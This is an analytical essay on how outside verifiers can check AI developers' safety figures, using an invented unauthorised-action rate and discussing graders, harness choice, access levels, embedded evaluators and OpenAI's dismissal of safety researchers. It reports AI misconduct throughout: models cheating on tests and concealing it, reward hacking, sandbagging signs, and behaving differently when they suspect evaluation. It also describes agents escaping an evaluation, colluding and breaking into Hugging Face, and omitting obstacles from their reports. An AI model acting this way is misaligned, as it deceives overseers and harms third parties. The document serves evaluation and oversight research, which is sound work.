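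An AI developer's safety figure is more like a carbon credit than a vaccination count. A verifier can re-score the transcripts behind Anthropic's 3.1%, much as an auditor recounts vaccination tally sheets, and may find no errors. But whether the figure predicts the model's behaviour in use depends on which scenarios the developer chose, much as a forest carbon credit depends on the comparison area.

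## Defining a safety metric so that an outsider can check it

A verifier cannot confirm or refute a percentage on its own. The claim must be specific enough to be proved false, so the developer and the relying party must first agree on what the developer counts, under which conditions, and which result would disprove the claim. Published figures often lack this detail. NPR notes that system cards can offer little explanation of how developers reached their results, and evaluators it interviewed said that there are no standards for what outside evaluation reports include.

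### An invented figure: 12 in 1,200

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent for office work, which reads files, sends messages and runs programs on a customer's systems. The developer reports 12 unauthorised actions in 1,200 test scenarios, a rate of 1.0%. The customer's contract sets a ceiling of 2%, or 24 in 1,200, so the agent seems to be well within the limit.

Even the word "actions" is open to dispute, because the 12 could come from 12 scenarios or from three in which the agent took four each. Real figures also depend on what is counted. Anthropic's 21% for the July 2026 cyber tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the share of Mythos 5's runs that included unsanctioned actions (nine of 43). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs for the whole exercise, which covered seven models. That is 8% of runs, or about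 16 actions per 100 runs. All these rates are correct, but the 8% does not show that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs.

The table lists what the parties need to settle, with possible entries for the invented developer. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which developers measure how much a model reads and writes.)

| Item | What to settle | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Counted event | Which behaviour counts, and whether the unit is an action, a run or a scenario | A scenario counts once if the agent uses any file, credential or system outside its permissions |
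| Model version | The exact model and its reasoning setting, since a product name can cover several | The build released on 1 March, at its default setting |
| Harness | Tools, instructions, memory, safeguards and computing budget | The customer's own configuration, safeguards on, at most 2 million tokens per scenario |
| Scenarios | Who wrote them, what work they cover and how the developer drew them | 1,200 drawn at random from a pool of 6,000 based on the customer's tasks |
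| Attempts | Runs per scenario, and how to combine them | One run each |
| Grader | Who or what decides that an action was unauthorised, and how often it errs | A language model grades every run; people read all flagged runs and a sample of the rest |
| Exclusions | Which runs the developer may drop, and who decides | Only runs in which the computers failed, with the number published |
| Threshold | The ceiling, and how to treat chance variation | At most 2%, with the statistical rule agreed beforehand |
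| Expiry | The date or event after which the figure no longer counts | Six months, or any change of model or harness |

The parties should settle these entries before the tests run. A developer that chooses the grader or the exclusions after seeing the results may, even in good faith, keep the choices that make its results look better. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a November 2026 pilot between OpenAI and Apollo Research began with four claims stated in advance.

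### How correct arithmetic can give another rate

Each row below changes one entry in the invented developer's definition. Every division is right, and every change takes the rate over the ceiling.

| Change | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None: the figure as reported | 12 ÷ 1,200 | 1.0% |
| A harness without the developer's added rules | 38 ÷ 1,200 | 3.2% |
| A grader that catches 18 cases the first one missed | 30 ÷ 1,200 | 2.5% |
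| 100 dropped scenarios put back, 20 of them with unauthorised actions | 32 ÷ 1,300 | 2.5% |
| Only the 500 scenarios in which the agent got far enough to misbehave | 12 ÷ 500 | 2.4% |

The harness row covers a hypothetical case in which the developer tested the agent with extra instructions to stay within its permissions, and the customer's setup lacks them. If those instructions had cut the rate by 68%, the smallest effect of added instructions in Anthropic's Siren test, removing them would raise the count from 12 to about 38. If they had cut it by 96%, the largest effect in that test, the count would rise to 300, a rate of 25%.

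Graders miss some misbehaviour and wrongly flag some harmless runs. Agents produce long transcripts, so another language model often does the first reading. AISI used one in a study of cheating that put five models through 475 runs each, and found cheating by all five. It revised the grader several times to reduce false alarms and tested it against cases that people had found, but still treats its counts as lower bounds. False alarms matter as much as missed cases when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs would flag about 12 of 1,200 runs from an agent that never misbehaved. A verifier therefore has to read some of the runs that the grader passed, as well as the 12 it flagged. Asking the model whether it misbehaved is a poor substitute for reading the runs. When AISI asked, models named their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time, according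 to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

Exclusions need the most careful drafting, because the grounds for them usually sound reasonable. For example, a developer might exclude every scenario that turned out to be impossible to solve. That rule would have removed AISI's most striking case of cheating from the count. Staff had accidentally misconfigured a scenario so that it couldn't be solved, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

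The invented contract could require the developer to report the rate with and without runs in which the model's reasoning shows that it thought nothing was real, since a developer might drop these runs too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to keep them. It describes a simulated re-creation of AISI's July test in which Mythos 5 often decided, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

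What the 1.0% means depends on how many times the developer runs each scenario. If every scenario carries the same 1% risk on each run, the chance of at least one unauthorised action in five runs of a scenario is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If 12 scenarios always provoke the behaviour and the rest never do, the share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised action stays at 1.0% however often the developer repeats them. One run per scenario cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters to a customer whose staff repeat the same tasks every day. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, puts GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of gaming its tasks at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. One scenario in 25 is 4%, so the 0.8% must come from repeated runs or partial scores.

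### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), which advises outside evaluators on what to report, starts from the claim being tested, because different claims need different harnesses. To show what a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build. To compare two models, it should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To show that safeguards hold, it should mount the strongest credible attack within a stated budget.

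OpenAI cites cases in which the test setup changed the result. When AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when its harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts in context. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe a score that is still rising as a result for that harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do.

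The guidance also lists five hazards that can make a score misleading:

- *Reward hacking*: the model gets credit through a shortcut. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers found that some successes were shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.
- *Refusals*: the model declines the task, so the test does not show whether it could have done it.
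- *Contamination*: the tasks or answers were in the training data, or the model can look them up.
- *Broken problems*: a task has a wrong answer key, a missing file or an unfair scoring rule.
- *Sandbagging*: the model deliberately does badly. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to restrictions, and it still answered correctly. But Apollo found clear signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with none in the control samples.

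OpenAI wants reports to state the claim, the content of the test, the system, the budget, the methods for drawing out performance and the checks for these hazards. This covers most of the checklist above but omits a threshold and an expiry date, which a contract needs even though a research report does not. OpenAI also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible because many users will work through Codex, but it makes the measurement depend partly on the developer's own product.

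OpenAI notes in a footnote that its guidance does not try to settle how outsiders should test misalignment or *propensity*, which means what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. This limits how far the guidance applies to the invented 1.0%, because an unauthorised-action rate measures propensity. Someone measuring capability can keep strengthening the harness, because the usual error is to underestimate the model. In a propensity test, neither a stronger nor a weaker harness is always the safer choice. A stronger harness lets the agent work for longer, which gives it more chances to overstep and may change how it does so. For a customer, the best harness to test with is the one the customer will use.

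### Four questions, and which ones a contract can settle

A request to "verify the 1.0%" could mean any of four things.

To check whether the developer computed the figure correctly, the verifier recounts the scenarios, applies the scoring rule to a sample of transcripts and reviews everything the developer excluded. A contracted verifier can do this today if it sees all the runs, including the dropped ones.

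*Can someone else reproduce it?* The verifier runs the tests again on the same model in the same harness. The count will usually differ from 12 by chance alone, so the parties need to agree in advance how large a difference matters. A contracted check can answer this question too, but only while the original conditions still exist, which may not be long. AISI gave its agents internet access as standard until the July incident, then paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how, by October, it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. AISI would not now rerun the tests behind the nine-in-43 result under the original conditions, and it should not.

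To check whether the tests represent real use, a verifier can compare the scenarios with the customer's work and say where they differ. OpenAI recommends tests that match the mix and length of tasks in deployment, and the verifier can apply that standard. It is harder to establish whether the model behaves the same way in tests and in deployment. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, warns that traditional test results may correlate poorly with behaviour in deployment. It proposes starting from past conversations, with identifying details removed, and seeing how the new model handles them. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see such conversations because they are private. A contracted check can therefore give only a partial answer, and much of the evidence will come from the developer.

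A reported figure may not measure safety. An agent might take fewer unauthorised actions because it respects its permissions, because it isn't capable enough to find the credentials, or because it gives up on difficult work. The customer would welcome only the first explanation. A figure can also stay flat while a related behaviour gets worse. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

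Tests of supposedly similar behaviour can rank the same models differently. Gray Swan gives Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 the same rate of reward hacking, 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a benchmark Goodhart Labs is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. A verifier could confirm all four numbers without being able to tell a customer which model is safer. Verifiers can sometimes show that a figure is a bad measure of safety, but no contracted check can yet show that one is a good measure. Unless the contract states this limit, the customer may take a correct recount as proof of safety. Buyers of carbon credits made a similar mistake when auditors accurately checked an invalid measure.

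Outside evaluators share these doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to generalize results much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI well, and that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation. AISI calls testing whether a model *will* misbehave a "significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what it can do. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 as research assistants, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety work. AISI still declined to conclude that they never would, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that suspecting a test had changed the models' behavior.

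None of them thinks the tests are worthless. Conrad Stosz of Transluce counts evaluation results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it.

### Evaluation awareness

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model that recognises a test can look less dangerous than it is, either by underperforming on capability tests or by acting more cooperatively than it otherwise would.

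AI models now commonly recognise that they may be in an evaluation. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warned that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

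The developers' own system cards give similar evidence. OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal states as well as its words, and a judge model then scored each audit transcript. According to cheema, awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. This is compatible with AISI's 96%, because AISI counted every case in which the model considered that it might be being tested, whether or not this affected a choice. A buyer who wants a figure for test awareness also needs a definition of it.

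These percentages do not measure how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) does so by comparing six models at OpenAI in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether agents respect warnings they encounter while working, and the real cases came from anonymised Codex records. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports. The models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

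The likely reason is that many models misidentified the test's purpose. Some took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions planted in their material, and presumably treated the warning as one of these. They succeeded 22.8% of the time, while those that identified the purpose correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling models only that they were in a test had no significant effect, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The researchers matched real cases to test cases only approximately and studied only six models, so the exact gaps may not hold elsewhere. The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison because the researchers controlled what they told the models.

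Other evidence suggests that a model may behave better when it suspects a test, which is more worrying because the measured rate would then be too low. In one test environment built to tempt models into cheating, peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative. But if suspicion lowered the invented agent's rate in every scenario by the same proportion as Fable 5.2's, the agent's rate without suspicion would be nearly 5%, well over the ceiling.

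Experts with good access can disagree about what explains a result. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after the July incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they differ on whether the cause is improved training or awareness of the test. A hired verifier with less access is unlikely to settle such a question in a few weeks.

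The verifier can still report the rate separately for runs in which the model said it suspected a test, check whether the result changes when the model is told the test's purpose, and ask the developer for the rate of the same behaviour in real use. None of these fully solves the problem, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. If the rate varies widely between these conditions, the verifier should report the range, and the customer should not treat 1.0% as a forecast.

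### Tests known in advance, and settings that change afterwards

A developer that knows the scenarios can prepare for them, even without intending to cheat, much as clinics in Benin could learn what was on the inspectors' checklist. OpenAI built tests from failures it had seen in a model that works for long periods, and found that improving on those tests also made the model safer in use. That finding supports training against known failures, but not using the same scenarios to certify the result. In the invented contract, the verifier could draw some of the 1,200 scenarios from a set that the developer has never seen. OpenAI's guidance also favors private or newly written tasks where evaluators can get them.

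Even secret scenarios go out of date, because a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) warns that newer models more easily notice invented data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. Even simulations based on real conversations have this problem if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. A verifier who reuses last year's scenarios on this year's model may therefore measure a different mixture of the model's ordinary behaviour and its reaction to a suspected test, even though the model is the only item on the checklist that has changed.

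Settings can also change after the check. The developer may update the model, or the customer may connect the agent to a new database or give it permission to send payments. The 1.0% would still be correct for the old system. The verifier's test may also have differed from the product already. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying ability, so their results do not describe how the public version ordinarily behaves.

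METR set a good precedent for handling such changes. When it expanded its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup, so that readers would not mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the models. The invented developer could likewise retest its agent on a smaller set of scenarios after each update. An expiry clause would set out which changes end the customer's right to rely on the old figure. For example, giving the agent permission to send payments should trigger the clause, but changing the logo on its screen should not.

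## Deciding what access the verifier needs

A verifier's access determines what it can confirm. With only a customer account, it could test the invented developer's agent on its own scenarios, but it would never learn that the developer had dropped 100 runs. If it had the complete logs, it could recount the 12 in 1,200 without running the model. A buyer should therefore start from the claim and ask for the access that would reveal the error if the claim were false.

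### From a customer account to the compute records

The table runs roughly from access that anyone can buy to records that few outsiders see, but later rows are not always more useful. For example, developers guard a model's *weights* (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) more closely than almost anything else, yet the weights cannot help a verifier find a dropped run.

| Access | What a verifier can confirm about the 12 in 1,200 | What it must take on trust |
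|---|---|---|
| Public product | How today's agent behaves in the verifier's own scenarios | Everything about the original runs |
| Permissive API | Whether the developer's scenarios give a similar rate when the verifier runs them | That the developer is supplying the model it tested |
| Reasoning and output probabilities | How often the agent suspected a test or came close to overstepping | That the written reasoning reflects what drove the action |
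| Version without safeguards | How much of the low rate is due to the safeguards | How the released combination behaves |
| Weights and fine-tuning | Whether the tested and released models are identical, and whether the model hides abilities | How the developer ran and scored the test |
| Test logs | The count, the grading and the exclusions | That the logs are complete |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer fixed its rules before seeing results | Whatever nobody wrote down |
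| Staff interviews | Why people made particular choices, and which tests they abandoned | The staff's candour and memory |
| Compute records | Whether the developer ran more tests than it reported | What happened in the extra runs |

An API is a connection through which other programs use a model. A permissive API has high usage limits and adjustable settings, and the developer agrees not to suspend the verifier's account for sending suspicious prompts. With this access, the verifier can repeat the 1,200 scenarios if the developer hands them over along with the harness.

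Customers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. The full text helps a verifier distinguish an agent that respected its permissions from one that looked for a password and failed to find it. Output probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to each possible next token, can reveal rare behaviour that repeated runs would miss. Suppose an agent has found a password file and has a 0.5% chance of using it. A verifier who repeated that moment 100 times would see no misuse about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). If the choice depends on only a few tokens, the verifier could read the risk from the probabilities in one attempt. Most choices depend on more than that, because an agent may reason for several pages first and reach the same action through many lines of reasoning.

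Safeguards can make a model look better behaved than it is. If the agent attempted an unauthorised action in 60 of 1,200 scenarios and a separate filter blocked 48 of those attempts, the developer could correctly report 12 unauthorised actions, a rate of 1%. A customer who switched the filter off would face a rate of 5%. A verifier can discover the higher rate only by testing a version without the filter or by reading logs that record blocked attempts.

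The verifier can examine the weights on the developer's machines without taking a copy. It can compute digital fingerprints of the tested and released files there and check that they match. Fine-tuning, or training the model a little further, helps to expose sandbagging, because a model that hides an ability may show it after training on a few examples. In 2023 ARC Evals (now METR) tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 without being able to fine-tune them, so its work left open what the final model could do. A reliable judgement would have needed both the final version and fine-tuning. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can also try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, then see whether the unauthorised-action rate rises.

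The logs matter most for the recount. They should come straight from the system that recorded the runs, because a folder assembled by the developer may omit some, even by accident. The verifier can also check the logs against compute records. If an average scenario uses 500,000 tokens, 1,200 runs need about 600 million. If the records show 1.8 billion tokens charged to the test, the developer may have spent the difference on debugging, or it may have run the whole set three times and published the best result. With a true rate of 1.5%, the lowest of three sets would average about 1.2%. That difference is modest, but it could bring a borderline figure under a ceiling.

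Internal documents can show that a developer's private view was less reassuring than what it published. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but outsiders could not have seen the difference without access to the private report.

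Interviews fill gaps in the documents. An engineer may remember an abandoned test that no report mentions, or know that a colleague rewrote the grader after a bad result. But if the company chooses the interviewees or sits in on the interviews, both it and the verifier will hear less than they should.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Access also determines how confident an auditor can be in its findings. In January 2026 a group of researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. All four depend on secure access to non-public information.

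| Level | Kind of audit | What a verifier might conclude about the 12 in 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Time-limited, and reliant on much of what the company supplies | The records we received support the figure |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | We drew the records ourselves, and they agree with what staff and other records told us |
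| AAL-3 | Stronger assurance than AAL-2, though short of ruling out deception | Hiding a damaging set of runs would have been difficult |
| AAL-4 | Able to rule out material deception | The developer did not hide enough runs to change the answer |

The right-hand column applies the scale to the invented example. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider both feasible now, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need technical and organisational advances. No verifier can therefore currently sell a buyer proof that a developer has hidden nothing.

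The proposal's other main point is that an audit can be right about one component and still mislead people about the company. A verifier might correctly confirm the office agent's 1.0% while the same developer runs a stronger, unreleased model on its own network with wider permissions and weaker monitoring. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, escaped from an internal evaluation, so even a faultless audit of the products OpenAI was selling would have missed them. The researchers therefore want audits to cover internal use of AI, information security and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as the models it releases.

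Most buyers of a single figure need less than this. A customer checking the office agent can reasonably pay for a narrow verification if the verifier's report names the component and nobody quotes the result as a verdict on the developer.

### What outside reviewers saw, and what they could conclude

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the danger that its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2025) reviewed that argument. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other materials. METR then asked for more non-public evidence and received it in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

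METR endorsed the overall judgement, with criticisms. Its access was suited to checking that judgement, because someone checking an argument needs the evidence behind it and a chance to ask what is missing. But most of the evidence came from Anthropic. According to METR, it included Anthropic's capability tests, alignment audit and observations of models in use. METR had its own estimates of how long a task the models could complete, but it had not made them for this review. METR also acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review, which rules out the top level of the AAL scale.

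Later reviews of the same kind show that this access can support an unwelcome conclusion. For its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and gave its opinion of each of five redactions, so that readers could tell whether Anthropic had removed anything that mattered. It found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) decided that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and METR thought that its small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence of overall risk. The report with the private estimate just below two followed in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was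 low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The outside review of gpt-oss answered a narrower question. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. According to METR's list of its publications, METR reviewed the methods of those experiments and made recommendations, and OpenAI followed up. Like any methodology review, this one produced no independent measurement. The release removed much of the access problem, since outsiders could then run and fine-tune the models without OpenAI's permission. But their findings would come too late to stop the release, and no one could recall the weights.

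The Hugging Face break-in prompted METR's August 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the break-in, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Two METR employees and a contractor carried out METR's work, according to CNBC (2026). They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* adds that METR found an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by using hidden information.

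The investigators could not have reached these findings by testing the public product. They used internal records to count the agents and trace what the agents did. Their conclusion about motive is less certain because it depends on how far the agents' written reasoning can be trusted. The investigation covered 1,200 agents in one incident, so a customer cannot use it to estimate how often an OpenAI agent will take an unauthorised action in ordinary work. That estimate would require a sample of ordinary runs.

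METR has also tried to get past developers' defences. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and in October 2026 METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a Redwood employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from an earlier pilot with more developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and none had the right to approve publication. Because these developers have already granted this access, at least for a month-long pilot, it is harder for any of them to call a similar request unreasonable.

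### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access close to that of its staff, but is employed by someone else. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says it wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

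Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

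How much the excluded material matters depends on the claim being verified. METR would not need to know a model's architecture to repeat a count of unauthorised actions. It might need to if Anthropic claimed that monitors could still read a new model's reasoning, because a change in architecture could move reasoning out of the text. Without customer data, METR must rely on Anthropic for any comparison between tests and real use.

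METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, which Reuters describes as follows.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

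SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Because SecureBio needs approval to publish, outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it is still working on the review or has finished and not received permission. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic said in September, as quoted by CNBC, that no standards existed for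 what embedded evaluators should see. The arrangement depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill, and some security specialists doubt that six people can cover a company of its size.

OpenAI has promised something similar with less detail. Chief executive Sam Altman said on 12 September that the company would follow Anthropic in expanding access for outside evaluators. On 9 October OpenAI said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and was committed to embedding them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Its pilot with Apollo Research followed in November.

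### The OpenAI dismissals

That October statement was mainly a response to a dispute over staff who talked to evaluators. At the start of the month OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in an open letter, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not published the details because, it says, it generally keeps employment matters private. The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI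 said the misconduct went further than that.

The former employees call the stated reasons a pretext. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang warned remaining staff that they too could lose their jobs for raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

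The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI may hold proof of a serious breach that it cannot fairly publish, and the researchers may be correct that nobody ever showed them any. Both accounts involve the researchers' contact with outside organisations, which is enough to cause problems for a verifier. Balesni says that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their personal phones for messages to third parties. If that fear is widespread, an evaluator could get every interview it asks for and still learn very little.

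Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. METR's exercise on OpenAI's monitoring systems came out on 22 October, so the relationship survived at least that long, although some of that work may have preceded the dispute. A verifier can reduce the risk to staff by getting the developer to state in writing, before any interviews, which subjects employees may discuss and that they may do so without a manager present. Korbak's account suggests that having outside contact in one's job description may not be enough protection.

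### Trade secrets, security and law

Developers have real reasons to limit access, and the trade-secret objection is hardest to answer when the verifier needs the secret information as evidence. The clearest case is METR's assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times the earlier rate would not have surprised the staff.

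METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information in this assessment, apparently a broader right than it has under the embedded arrangement. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

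Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap, and so add to the risk that METR was worried about. This is a good argument against publishing the evidence but not against giving verifiers access to it, since METR saw it without a roadmap leaking. The argument also leaves room for a second verifier to see the same evidence under the same terms, which would give the public somewhat more than one organisation's word.

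Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for society to base safety standards on opaque expert judgement. Companies rarely make structured claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra's argument is strongest for broad judgements such as "the risk is low", where two competent reviewers could read the same evidence differently. It is weaker for a count like 12 in 1,200, which a trusted verifier can check in private against published rules.

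Sharing sensitive files with an outside verifier also creates a security risk, because it gives thieves another target. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March 2026 attackers stole a key for accessing public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer could reasonably cite these incidents as a reason not to send METR its weights, but they would be a poor reason to stop METR's staff from working in the developer's offices on a company laptop.

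Several arrangements can narrow these disputes:

- *A secure room.* The verifier reads logs and documents on the developer's machines and takes away only notes that the developer has checked for secrets. The developer must not be able to remove an unfavourable finding at the same time, so the parties need to agree what counts as a secret before the work starts.
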